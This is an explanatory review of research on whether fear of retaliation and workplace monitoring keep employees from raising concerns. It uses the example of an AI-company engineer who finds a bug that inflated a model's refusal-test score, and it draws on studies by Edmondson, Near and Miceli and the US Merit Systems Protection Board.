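# How surveillance and fear of retaliation affect whether employees speak up

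## What counts as speaking up, retaliation and monitoring

Organizations learn about many of their own problems only because an employee mentions them. Researchers in management and psychology study when employees speak up and whether fear of punishment keeps others quiet. Whether close monitoring adds to that fear matters in practice at AI companies that watch employees to stop them from leaking model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model. These companies also rely on those employees to notice when something is unsafe.

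An engineer at such a company might find a fault in a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A bug kept a third of the requests from reaching the model, and the software counted each missing answer as a refusal, which inflated the score. The engineer can mention this to a colleague, tell her manager, call the company's ethics hotline, write to a regulator, or say nothing.

### Voice, silence and whistleblowing

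Employee voice means choosing to raise a problem, concern or idea with someone at work who could act on it. Telling the manager counts, and so does telling the colleague if the colleague can fix the test, but grumbling about it over lunch does not. Researchers draw a similar boundary. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2022), a review of 158 papers, excludes both talk that stays among peers and disclosures to outsiders. Evidence about the letter to the regulator is therefore mostly in the separate literature on whistleblowing.

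Employee silence means knowingly withholding a concern. An engineer who doesn't report a bug because she never noticed it is not silent in this sense, though to an observer she looks the same as one who noticed it and said nothing.

In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the management scholars Near and Miceli defined whistleblowing as "disclosure by organization members (former or current) of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to someone who may be able to act. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice but may have a duty to report it, as an internal auditor does. Some earlier writers had counted only people who went outside the organization. Near and Miceli also included those who complained inside it, partly because nobody had yet shown that the two processes differ. They pointed out that even a complaint to a supervisor reveals that somebody knows about the wrongdoing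 and wants it to end.

An internal report is a concern raised within the organization, with a manager, a hotline, a committee or the board. Whether it is also whistleblowing depends on what the reporter believes. The engineer's call to the hotline is an ordinary safety concern if she thinks the bug is an honest mistake, but it is whistleblowing if she thinks her managers knew about the bug and published the score anyway. Near and Miceli let the observer judge what is illegitimate, and they don't count suggestions for improving something the organization has a right to do as whistleblowing.

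### Why the kind of message matters

The engineer's risk depends a good deal on what she has to say. If she proposes a faster way to run the test, the worst likely result is that her manager ignores her. Admitting that she wrote the bug herself is harder. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) writes that people who admit an error may look incompetent, including to those who decide on raises, promotions and project assignments.

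A safety concern about someone else's test criticizes a colleague's work and may delay a launch. But Noort, Reader and Gillespie observe in *Speaking up to prevent harm*, a review of 48 articles, that the law sometimes requires people to raise safety concerns and protects them when they do. People also feel a stronger moral duty to speak up about a hazard than about a clumsy procedure, because an unreported hazard can quickly injure someone. A disclosure of wrongdoing accuses particular people, who often have power over the accuser's job. Taking it outside the company may add a dispute over confidentiality.

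Edmondson calls the condition that makes such risks bearable psychological safety, "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members expect that the team will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. This differs from being close-knit, since members of a cohesive group may be especially reluctant to disagree with one another. The belief is about the team, so an engineer can trust her teammates completely and still worry about what the legal department will do.

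Researchers often split voice into promotive voice, which offers ideas, and prohibitive voice, which warns of problems. Findings about one may not hold for the other. An earlier review also titled *Employee Voice and Silence* cites work by Liang and colleagues in which psychological safety was more closely linked to warnings than to ideas. A program that increases suggestions may therefore do little to increase warnings.

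In *I feel I have no voice*, Creese, Byrne and colleagues (2021) asked hospital doctors in Ireland whether they would raise concerns about their own working conditions. Of the 895 who answered, 227 said they would not. That figure does not measure silence about patient safety, which many of the doctors who would keep quiet about their hours or staffing treated as a separate matter. One junior doctor saw no point in complaining about conditions but would speak up immediately about a patient's care, and reported having done so before. Apathy was a more common reason for silence than fear. Of 200 written explanations, 140 expressed apathy, mostly a belief that nothing would change, and 78 expressed fear, with some doctors giving both reasons. A fifth of the invited doctors answered the survey, and their answers are stated intentions, so the proportions may not fit the whole profession.

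Noort and colleagues knew of no study that had directly compared safety concerns with other kinds of employee voice, so it is uncertain how far the differences between messages extend.

### Retaliation

Retaliation is harm done to someone because that person reported. It ranges from exclusion and poor reviews to dismissal. It can be hard to establish that the report caused the harm. Near and Miceli mention a US Defense Department auditor who reported overcharging for aircraft parts and then alleged that this led to an involuntary transfer. Employers transfer people for many reasons, so to tell whether this was retaliation, an outsider would need to know what would have happened to the auditor without the report.

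Most surveys cannot establish whether an employee was treated badly because she reported a problem, so they measure perceived retaliation, meaning retaliation as the employee describes it. This measure can overcount retaliation when an employee blames her report for a bad review she would have received anyway. It can also miss retaliation, for example when an employee never learns that a manager dropped her from a promotion list for reporting.

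Near and Miceli treat the organization's response as two decisions, whether to stop the practice and whether to punish the person who complained. A company might do both, repairing the test within a week and moving the engineer to a worse project within a month, and colleagues who see this may conclude that speaking up is risky. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful or wanted speech because they fear the consequences, whether or not anyone intends to punish them.

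### Kinds of monitoring

Kayas (2023) reviewed 269 articles in *Workplace surveillance* and found that employees usually take some monitoring for granted, and may even approve of it when it exposes favoritism or makes rewards fairer. Monitoring becomes controversial when it extends into private life or erodes autonomy and trust. Sociologists tend to call the practice surveillance and associate it with power, while psychologists tend to call it monitoring and mean something more neutral. Kayas uses the two words interchangeably.

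Electronic monitoring is the use of technology to record employees' activity, messages, files, location or performance. Which of these the employer records matters a great deal for someone with a concern to raise.

- Performance tracking measures output, such as calls handled or keystrokes per hour. It might show that the engineer spent an afternoon away from her assigned task, though not why.
- Reading of messages covers email, chat and sometimes documents. It can expose the concern itself, including a half-formed version that she sent to a friend to check whether she was right.
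- Logging of access to sensitive files records who opened what, and when. If only four people opened the test results before an anonymous complaint arrived, the log narrows the search to four.
- Physical surveillance uses cameras, badge readers and location data. It can place her in the office of the company's lawyer or a board member.

Traceability is how easily someone can link a report, or a conversation leading to one, to a named person. Access logs can increase traceability a lot, even when nobody reads any messages, whereas keystroke counts increase it little. A study of productivity software in a call center is therefore a poor guide to how file logging affects speaking up in a research laboratory.

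File logging is usually part of an insider-risk program, which is the staff, rules and monitoring an organization uses to detect and prevent theft, leaks or sabotage by its own people. Such a program typically limits who can open sensitive material, records each access and flags unusual behavior, such as a large download shortly before a resignation, for investigators to follow up. Background checks, staff training and procedures for cutting off departing employees' access are also common. These programs aren't meant to find critics, but an engineer who copies test results to document a bug can set off the same alert as a thief, and investigators will then want to know what she was doing.

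### Why a count of reports is hard to read

Suppose a company's hotline received 30 safety reports last year. Whether that is good news depends on quantities that the company cannot see:

**reports = problems × share noticed × share of those voiced**

Suppose a laboratory has 100 faults. If its staff notice 60% of them and report half of what they notice, they file 30 reports. Staff at a laboratory with 40 faults also file 30 reports if they notice 75% and report everything they notice. The two laboratories have the same number of reports, although the second is much safer. If staff at the first came to trust their managers and reported 80% of what they noticed, the count would rise to 48. A careless reader would conclude that the laboratory had become less safe, even though it still had 100 faults.

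In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) found higher detected rates of drug errors in hospital units whose staff rated their nurse managers more highly. She suspected that staff in these units were more willing to report errors.

Monitoring makes the number of reports even harder to interpret, because it can reduce reports in several ways. Cameras may deter misconduct, which leaves fewer problems to report. Software may catch a fault before any employee mentions it. Employees may also see the same faults as before but keep them to themselves, and only this last case is a chilling effect.

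To separate the terms, researchers must either count problems some other way, such as through an independent audit, or create a problem themselves. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) created one in *Walking the Plank*. Volunteers came to a London laboratory for what they believed was a study of creativity. In the last of three experiments, the instructions gave a plank's maximum load as 30 kilograms, although it could hold at least 125. A research assistant then prepared to walk across it. The researchers recorded who objected and afterwards asked the volunteers whether they had been concerned.

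| | Spoke up | Said nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 26 | 25 | 51 |
| Not concerned | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Total | 33 | 42 | 75 |

Of the 42 people who said nothing, 17 had no concern to withhold, so counting all 42 as silent would have overstated silence by two thirds. Seven people objected without feeling concerned, which shows that the equation is a simplification, since some people report out of caution without believing there is a problem. In a company, several people may also report the same fault. A weakness in the measure of concern is that volunteers gave it after the event, when those who had kept quiet had some reason to say they had never worried.

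### What different kinds of evidence can show

Studies of speaking up differ in what they measure and in how well they can establish a cause. The list below ranks the main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest, on whether fear or monitoring changes how many concerns people actually raise.

Attitude surveys measure whether employees trust the hotline or feel safe disagreeing with their manager. They can show which departments have frightened employees, but not whether anyone spoke up or stayed quiet. Questions about intentions come closer to measuring behavior, because respondents say what they would do in a given situation. Researchers can also vary the situation at random, describing a monitored office to some respondents and an unmonitored one to others. This provides good evidence of whether monitoring changes what people say they would do, but not of whether it changes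 what they actually do.

Measures of recalled behavior ask employees about real events, such as whether they saw misconduct last year and whether they reported it. Unlike company logs, these measures can include concerns that nobody raised. But people sometimes misremember what they did or describe it too favorably. In the plank experiment, 19% of participants misreported whether they had spoken up, even though they answered within the same session. In the experiment before it, 23% did, and they more often claimed to have spoken up when they hadn't than the reverse. General questionnaires may be less accurate. In the first experiment, Noort and colleagues adapted three items from an established voice scale, such as whether people had pointed out problems as they appeared. The answers had no detectable correlation with the behavior the researchers had observed.

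Recorded reports, such as hotline logs and incident databases, are evidence of what people did. They omit concerns raised privately with a manager, and they are subject to all the ambiguity of the equation above.

Natural experiments use a change that reaches some workplaces and not others, such as a whistleblower protection law that one state passes and its neighbor does not. If reports rise only where the law applies, the law is a plausible cause. This comparison assumes that reports in the two states would have followed the same trend without the law. A rise in reports could still reflect more wrongdoing, less fear, or both.

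Randomized trials remove most doubts about cause because they assign treatments by chance. In the first plank experiment, 40% of participants who received a weight limit objected, compared with 20% of those who did not. In the second, which had 69 participants, hinting that the assistant would react badly to an objection had no significant effect. These results may not apply to workplaces, because the volunteers had no job to lose and little reason to care what the assistant thought of them. A trial among real employees would avoid this problem, and an employer could run one on monitoring by introducing it at some sites before others. Punishing employees at random for reporting would be unethical, so the best evidence on retaliation will usually come from natural experiments and weaker kinds of study.

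## How employees weigh whether to speak

An employee who notices a problem has to answer several questions before she reports it. In Near and Miceli's 1985 model of whistleblowing, she decides whether what she has seen is wrong, and then whether to tell anyone. Most of the same questions arise with an ordinary safety concern.

People are more likely to judge that something is wrong when the evidence is clear and when what happened conflicts with their own values or the organization's stated ones. For example, the engineer whose test counted missing answers as refusals would find it hard to dismiss a log showing that a third of the requests never reached the model. If she only suspected that the test questions were too easy, she might put it down to a difference of opinion and not pursue it.

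Once an employee is sure that she has found a fault, she has to ask whether it is serious, whom to tell, whether telling them would help, whether she could fix it some other way, and how she might suffer for speaking up. The answers affect one another. Reporting a serious fault is more likely to work because the fault is more likely to get attention. If a hotline is well publicized, she knows where to go, and the publicity also suggests that management wants to hear from her and won't punish her for calling. She will give that less weight if she knows that the hotline has a long backlog or that the last caller fared badly.

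The risk of speaking up depends partly on how much an employee needs her employer. Near and Miceli expected people to report more readily when they had other job prospects, support from family, or a profession whose norms favored reporting. They thought an ambitious junior employee would be in a weaker position than one willing to leave, because a boss can block a promotion. By the same logic, an organization is less free to punish someone it cannot easily replace. These were predictions, some based on little evidence. For instance, Near and Miceli expected men to report more often than women partly because most published cases were about men.

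An employee may go through the sequence more than once. Near and Miceli cite case studies in which most corporate whistleblowers saw themselves as loyal employees. These whistleblowers complained inside the company first and went outside only after managers rebuffed and punished them.

Near and Miceli thought that the prospect of success mattered more than the prospect of punishment. They cite a 1981 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that protects federal employees from improper treatment. The survey was sent to 12,000 randomly selected employees, and 65% responded. About 80% of respondents ranked whether a report would work among their two most important considerations, and about 40% included protection from retaliation. These are stated attitudes, and people may find it easier to say they care about results than to admit they are afraid.

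Near and Miceli suggested that someone who expects a report to achieve nothing won't make one, and so has no need to consider the punishment. Two studies from 1983 were consistent with this idea. In both, people's willingness to complain again depended on whether management's attitudes seemed to have changed, and had little to do with whether they had suffered retaliation. But everyone studied had already complained once, so the studies could not include anyone whom fear had kept from complaining at all.

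### A simple rule

Near and Miceli drew on expectancy theory, in which a person's motive to act depends on how likely she thinks each result is and how much she wants or dreads it. With only two possible results, a fix and a punishment, the theory reduces to a simple rule:

**speak when p × B > q × L**

Here p is the chance that speaking up gets the problem fixed, B is what the fix is worth to the speaker, q is the chance that someone punishes her for speaking, and L is what she would lose if punished. Her decision depends on what she believes these quantities to be, whether or not she is right.

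Suppose the engineer sees a 30% chance of a fix that she values at 100, and a 5% chance of a punishment that she values at -400. These numbers, like all those in the table, are invented.

| Situation | p × B | q × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | Speak |
| Chance of punishment doubles | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.10 × 400 = 40 | Stay silent |
| Chance of a fix halves | 0.15 × 100 = 15 | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | Stay silent |
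| A colleague will probably report it anyway | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | Stay silent |

The break-even value of q is p × B ÷ L, which here is 0.075. The engineer therefore stays quiet if she thinks the chance of punishment has risen from 5% to above 7.5%. When the possible loss is much larger than the benefit, a small change in q can decide whether she speaks, and monitoring might cause such a change by making a reporter easier to identify. She also stays quiet if p falls below 0.2, even though nobody has threatened her, and her employer couldn't tell from her silence alone which reason she had.

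In the last row, p is small because it measures only the difference her own report makes. If the fault has a 25% chance of being fixed without her report and a 30% chance with it, her report adds five percentage points. Everyone who knows about the fault can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody reports it.

B also leaves out any harm that she doesn't care about. The fault might do 10,000 worth of harm to the company and its customers, on the same scale, while she counts only 100 of that. Keeping quiet could then be sensible for her and very bad for everyone else. Near and Miceli expected people to report more readily when a practice harmed them directly than when they were acting for the public good.

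The rule also leaves out the harm that staying silent often does to the employee. If the engineer's guilt over keeping quiet counted as 15, she would speak even after the chance of punishment doubled, since 30 + 15 is more than 40. An internal auditor could also get into trouble for staying silent.

### What people withhold and why

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. This figure doesn't measure how often they stayed silent, since someone who had raised fifty concerns and withheld one would count among the 34. The participants had also volunteered for a study they knew was about speaking up, so they may have had more to say about it than most people.

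People most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 15 of the 40 mentioned. Fourteen mentioned problems with how the organization worked, or ideas for improving it. One man at a nonprofit said that staff generally did not tell project directors about "holes in the research process". Eight people had kept quiet about ethics or fairness, and seven about harassment or abuse.

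Most people gave more than one reason for staying silent. The table lists the consequences they expected.

| Expected consequence of speaking | People, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 12 |
| It would damage a relationship they relied on | 11 |
| Nothing would change | 10 |
| They would lose a job or promotion, or suffer some other punishment | 9 |
| It would hurt or embarrass someone else | 8 |

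Whether fear or futility matters more depends on what counts as fear. In these interviews, the expectation that nothing would change was about as common as fear of punishment, but fear was much more common if it includes worries about reputation and relationships. The Irish hospital doctors who would not raise concerns about their working conditions mentioned apathy more often than fear. *Encouraging Voice Over Time*, Rosen's review for practitioners, cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Hao and colleagues as evidence that apathy may be more common in general.

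Those social worries are hard to represent with q and L, because nobody has to decide to punish the speaker. Milliken and colleagues suggest how the damage might build up. Once people call someone a troublemaker, they hear her next question as an attempt to cause trouble. They leave her out of discussions, so she has less information and fewer people willing to help, and her work gets worse. Eventually she misses a promotion for what looks like a good reason. The researchers call this speculation, and they did not follow anyone over time to test it. If they are right, a rule that forbids managers to retaliate would prevent only part of the harm that comes from speaking up.

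Silence also spread from one person to another. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that other employees knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned caution from a colleague's experience. A woman in financial services knew that someone else had taken the same issue to the boss and been told to expect nothing more, so she concluded that she would get nowhere and would only make herself look bad. A rebuff can lower p and raise q for everyone who hears about it.

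A feeling of powerlessness could affect both sides of the rule, because an employee who feels powerless may doubt that her boss will listen and that she could defend herself if the boss took offense. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, Morrison, See and Pan found that this feeling plays a key role in silence. They ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees across many industries.

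### Fear without calculation

The rule describes someone who considers each case on its merits. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, found that employees often rely on general beliefs about when speaking up is unwise, which they take for granted and seldom examine. Ju, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Empowered to Break the Silence*, list five of these beliefs:

- The boss may take a suggestion as a personal challenge.
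- One needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem.
- One should not make the boss look bad in front of more senior people.
- One should not embarrass the boss in public.
- Speaking up harms one's career.

None of these beliefs is foolish, and in some offices all of them are true. But people may apply them where they are false. An engineer who has learned that she needs solid data might spend three weeks confirming a bug that her new manager would have been glad to hear about on the first day. She has carried over her value of q from somewhere else instead of estimating it for this manager. An employer that punishes nobody can therefore still have employees who stay silent. Such beliefs are also hard for a manager to correct, because an employee who never speaks up doesn't find out that it would have been safe.

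Near and Miceli had offered a similar explanation from the psychology of reinforcement. If reports of a certain kind of wrongdoing have repeatedly led to punishment, seeing that wrongdoing again becomes a cue to do nothing, and employees stay silent without weighing the risks and benefits of speaking.

In *Silenced by Fear* (2009), Kish-Gephart, Detert, Treviño and Edmondson argued that fear can silence people before they have thought about the consequences. When the fear is strong and there is little time to think, as when a senior executive snaps at someone in a meeting, the person may freeze. With milder fear and more time, she can weigh her options. After enough such experiences, silence may become a habit, and she stops feeling afraid because she no longer considers speaking. The paper is theoretical and draws on research about fear in general, so it does not measure how often silence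 arises this way.

Fear can also distort a deliberate decision. Milliken and colleagues cite research in which frightened people more easily recalled information that matched their fear, and so tended to overestimate the danger. Fear may therefore raise an employee's estimate of q, the chance of punishment, while the actual chance stays the same.

The rule probably fits some decisions better than others. Someone thinking of writing to a regulator may have weeks to consider it, talk to her family and consult a lawyer. An engineer who hears a colleague present the inflated score has perhaps ten seconds to interrupt. A new legal protection could therefore influence whether someone writes to the regulator without affecting whether the engineer interrupts.

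### Edmondson's hospital units

If fear keeps people quiet, teams that are less afraid should report more. The best-known evidence is Edmondson's 1996 hospital study, which found more detected drug errors in better-led units, although she had expected those units to make fewer errors.

She studied eight units, chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. Over six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. The error rate ranged from 2.3 per thousand patient days in the lowest unit to 23.7 in the highest. 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists also filled in a survey about their unit. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, spent time in each unit and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes.

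Detected errors had a correlation of 0.74 with staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching and 0.76 with ratings of the unit's performance. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly. The second researcher's ranking also matched the error rates closely, except for one unit.

Two further results favor the explanation that the better-led units were more honest about errors, rather than more careless. The manager's coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that came to light only because someone reported them, but 0.31 with errors that the investigators also found in the charts, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error had no relationship with the quality of leadership, which counts against the possibility that better-led units had patients who were more likely to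 react badly to drugs.

Staff accounts also fit this pattern. In the most open unit, the nurse manager thought it essential not to punish people for errors. In the most authoritarian one, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes another nurse from a punitive unit: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Edmondson told the magazine that the differences were between small groups, typically of four to 20 people, and could be seen between wards of the same hospital. An average for a whole organization could therefore hide a few frightened teams.

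The study is valuable because it counted errors that people reported, whereas most research in this field relies on questionnaires. But it covered only eight units, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report errors correlated at 0.55 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors anyone detected. Her explanation is plausible and the idea has held up, but these data alone don't prove it.

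### Fifty-one teams in a furniture company

For her 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. The teams ranged from sales and production to management and product development. To measure psychological safety, she asked questions such as whether the team held mistakes against people and whether members could bring up tough issues. Answers from the same team were much more alike than answers from different teams, as one would expect if safety is a shared belief.

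Edmondson compared team members' sense of safety with what she called learning behavior, which includes asking for help, seeking feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions. This measure is broader than employee voice and doesn't count the concerns employees raised. The correlation was 0.80 when team members rated both. Edmondson also surveyed 135 managers outside the teams who received the teams' work. When these managers rated the learning behavior, its correlation with members' sense of safety was 0.60.

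The study roughly tested both sides of the rule. Edmondson reasoned that people would reveal an error if they believed both that the team would not reject them and that it could do something useful with the information. The first belief resembles a low q and the second a high p. Once she accounted for safety, confidence in the team's abilities did almost nothing to help predict members' own ratings of learning behavior, though it still helped predict the outsiders' ratings.

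p may still matter more than this result suggests. The three questions about confidence were a less reliable measure than the seven about safety, which makes any effect harder to detect. They also measured something slightly different from p. An engineer may think her team can achieve anything it sets out to do and still doubt that it will delay a launch because of her bug.

In interviews, members of a team that stained furniture parts recalled blaming one another for defects two years earlier, under another leader. Now, when they were unsure about a part, they asked colleagues from outside the team to look at it without saying what they suspected. But a longtime member of a team that produced brochures complained that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well". Outside managers thought the brochure team had about as much support from the company as two similar teams whose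 members felt safer, so a shortage of resources probably wasn't the main reason its members felt less safe.

Edmondson measured everything at about the same time, so the study could not show what caused what. Feeling safe may encourage people to discuss errors, but a team that discusses errors without anyone suffering for it will also come to feel safer. Edmondson thought both effects were likely. A team might also feel safe because it is doing well and has little unpleasant to discuss. All 51 teams worked for one company with a reputation for good management.

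### Rank within a team

People on the same team may face quite different risks when they speak up. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making It Safe*, surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units in the United States and Canada. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists.

The gap was smaller in units where nurses and therapists said that the doctors in charge invited and valued other people's views. Nembhard and Edmondson call this leader inclusiveness, and they argue that it requires both the invitation and the appreciation. A leader who asks for concerns but reacts badly to the first one probably makes things worse.

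Units whose staff felt safer were also more engaged in improving the quality of care. On seven-point scales, a unit that scored one point higher on safety scored 0.62 points higher on engagement. Staffing levels did not explain the difference. However, staff scored higher on engagement if they agreed, for example, that more staff were joining improvement efforts or that they would like to be very involved in the coming year. These are attitudes and intentions, and a nurse who hopes to join an infection control committee may still hesitate to correct a surgeon.

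The sample probably favored well-run units. All the units belonged to a program for improving care, 23 of the 40 invited took part, and 46% of the staff contacted in those units responded. Nembhard and Edmondson did not test whether training doctors to be more inclusive would help. A doctor's behavior may make nurses feel safe, but doctors also find it easier to invite comments from a team that already gets along.

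### Speaking up and staying silent

*Psychological Safety: A Meta-Analytic Review and Extension* (Frazier and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. People who felt safer also tended to share more information, learn more and perform better. Combining samples makes the estimate more precise and shows that the result does not depend on a single company, but it cannot remove a bias that most of the original studies share.

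An employee can speak up more often than a colleague and also stay silent more often. Over a month, an engineer might raise six concerns and withhold four, while a colleague with little on his mind raises one and withholds none. Many researchers had treated silence as the absence of voice, which is nearly true only for a single concern, since an employee either mentions it or doesn't.

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, found that speaking up and staying silent have somewhat different causes. How much people spoke up depended more on whether they thought they could make a difference, while how much they withheld depended more on whether they felt safe. A company that protects people from punishment might thus hear some of the concerns that employees have been keeping back, but it may also have to show that reports lead to changes if it wants employees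 to look for problems.

The rule doesn't predict this split. Under p × B > q × L, a higher chance of a fix and a lower chance of punishment can each lead an employee to speak, and it makes no difference which comes first. One possible explanation is that people don't always consider both chances. Someone excited about an idea may never think about punishment, and a frightened employee may never ask whether her boss would act.

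Recent research treats futility and risk as beliefs about speaking up that employees learn together. In *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention*, Shin and Kim (2026) surveyed 346 employees of digital platform companies in South Korea about how widely people in their organization believed that speaking up was useless or risky. Respondents who saw this belief as more widespread also reported more helplessness, more burnout and less interest in their work, and those who reported these problems were more inclined to leave. Shin and Kim treat futility and risk as parts of a single perception, so their results can't show which does more damage. They also measured only intentions to leave, in a single survey. If such employees do leave, the company loses people who know about its problems and the chance to hear about those problems from them later.

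The response to one report affects whether an employee makes another. Rosen describes research in which employees spoke up more after their ideas were accepted and less after they were rejected. Rejection did less harm when the manager gave a considerate explanation, which matters because managers have to turn down many suggestions, some for good reasons that the employee can't see. An engineer who reports a bug and hears nothing for a month may conclude that her reports have almost no chance of being acted on, even if her manager fixed the bug the same afternoon and forgot to tell her.

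The chance of a fix also depends on who speaks and when. Rosen reports that managers respond better to people with expertise, credibility and status, and that an idea is easier to use early in a project. The bug in the engineer's test would be a small correction in the first week but a crisis the day before a launch. That gives her a reason to speak early, which conflicts with the belief that she needs solid data first. Rosen notes that researchers know more about getting employees to speak up once than about getting them to continue.

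### When the same people answer every question

In most of this research, employees report both how safe they feel and how much they speak up, often in the same questionnaire. Someone who is in a good mood, likes the company or wants to sound consistent may give favorable answers to both. The two measures would then rise and fall together even if feeling safe had no effect on speaking up.

In the furniture company Edmondson studied, differences in psychological safety accounted for about 63% of the variation between teams in learning behavior when team members rated both, but about 35% when outside observers rated the behavior. Some of the drop may have come from the observers seeing less of what the teams did. The observers may also have been judging the teams in general, because their ratings of learning behavior were hard to tell apart from their ratings of performance.

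In *Reading the Wind*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2022) asked employees of several companies how psychologically safe they felt, and four weeks later asked them how much they kept to themselves. Among the 212 who completed both surveys, those who felt safer tended to keep less to themselves, as expected, but the correlation was weak (−0.13) and not statistically significant. Safety accounted for less than 2% of the variation in silence.

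The same study gives a reason for caution about dismissing the stronger results elsewhere as mostly an illusion. Safety had a correlation of 0.41 with the quality of employees' relationships with their bosses, which Chen and colleagues also measured four weeks later, so a four-week delay does not automatically make a correlation disappear. Feeling safe may really have little to do with how much people say they withhold, or people may be poor judges of their own silence. Both measures were still self-reports, so the delay dealt with passing moods but not with lasting habits in how people answer questions.

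Larger surveys don't solve the problem either. Ju and colleagues matched 3,717 employees' answers to two surveys, taken two weeks apart, at an electronics group in China. Employees whose supervisors gave them more say in decisions reported more interest in their work and less silence. But the second survey measured both interest and silence. Fewer than half of the 8,079 people who answered the first survey appear in the final sample. The company's personnel department also assigned the ID numbers that linked each person's answers. The numbers were random and the responses anonymous, but an employee afraid of speaking up might well have been wary of a numbered questionnaire about silence.

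In the London plank experiment, people's questionnaire answers did not match what they did, which is another reason to doubt self-reports. Edmondson's hospital study largely avoids this weakness because investigators counted the errors while staff rated their managers. Its limitation is that nobody knew how many errors there were to report.

A better study would ask half the members of each team how safe they feel, then plant a harmless fault in the team's work and record whether the other half report it. Researchers would know that the problem existed, and the result wouldn't depend on how employees rate their own courage.

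## How often people who report wrongdoing are punished

An employee deciding whether to speak up doesn't know q, the chance that someone will punish her for it. Estimates of how often people are punished for reporting wrongdoing range from about 8% to about two thirds. Much of this gap exists because researchers surveyed different groups and counted different things as punishment. Nearly all the figures are for perceived retaliation, as recalled by people who say they made a report. Because the figures are for reports of wrongdoing, they may overstate the risk of raising a safety concern that accuses nobody.

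Near and Miceli (1996), in *Whistle-Blowing*, reviewed research on the common belief that most whistleblowers suffer retaliation. The longest run of evidence on this belief comes from surveys by the US Merit Systems Protection Board. In its surveys of 1980, 1983, 1992 and 2010, most federal employees who had openly reported wrongdoing did not say that anyone had punished or threatened them for it.

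### Four surveys of federal employees

In 1978 Congress made it illegal to punish federal employees for disclosing lawbreaking, mismanagement or a serious danger to the public. Two years later the Merit Systems Protection Board mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of staff at 15 departments and agencies. According to the Board's report, *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), about 45% of respondents said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, and 30% of those had reported it.

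The Board then asked people who had reported wrongdoing what had happened to them, excluding those who were never identified. About 20% said they had suffered reprisal or been threatened with it. More than half said nothing had happened, and about 11% said management had given them credit. The rest described something unpleasant short of reprisal, such as annoyed coworkers.

Later surveys found higher rates, with 24% in 1983 and 37% in 1992, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993), and 36% in 2010, according to the Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). But over the same 30 years, a growing share of people who reported wrongdoing stayed anonymous, which considerably affects how these rates should be interpreted.

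| Survey | Replies | Reporters whose identity became known | Of those, said they suffered reprisal or a threat | As a share of all reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8,592 | 76% | 20% | 15% |
| 1983 | 4,897 | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| 1992 | 13,432 | 53% | 37% | 20% |
| 2010 | about 42,000 | 43% | 36% | 15% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, on the Board's assumption that nobody punishes a reporter without knowing who she is. Under that assumption, a reporter's overall chance of punishment was about the same in 2010 as in 1980, although the chance for reporters whose identity was known had nearly doubled. The fourth column applies to an employee who signs her name, and the fifth applies to one who doesn't yet know whether her name will come out.

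The assumption may be slightly wrong, since a manager can act on a suspicion that the reporter never hears about. The surveys also differ in method. The 1980 survey covered only 15 agencies, and the Board sent its questionnaires to people's homes. In 1983 the Board sent them to the office, where some employees may have been less willing to write down what they had seen.

The rate of punishment rose between 1983 and 1992, even though Congress had strengthened the law in 1989. This raises doubts about whether legal protection is enough, but it doesn't show that the new law failed. Half of those who saw wrongdoing in 1992 reported it, compared with 30% in 1983. If the additional reporters were people who would previously have thought it too dangerous, the rate of punishment among reporters could rise without managers becoming harsher.

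### One survey, four rates

The rate of reprisal in the 2010 survey varied with the question asked. When identified reporters chose from a list of possible consequences, 22% said they had received an actual reprisal and 13% said someone had threatened them with one. When asked separately whether they had experienced "some type of reprisal or threat of reprisal by management" in the past 12 months, 36% said yes. Even if nobody had chosen both items on the list, the two would total only 35%, so the wording seems to have made some difference.

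In the same survey, about 1% of respondents (roughly 400 of more than 40,000) said they had personally suffered reprisal or a threat. The share is small because only 11% had seen any wrongdoing, and many of those told nobody or stayed anonymous.

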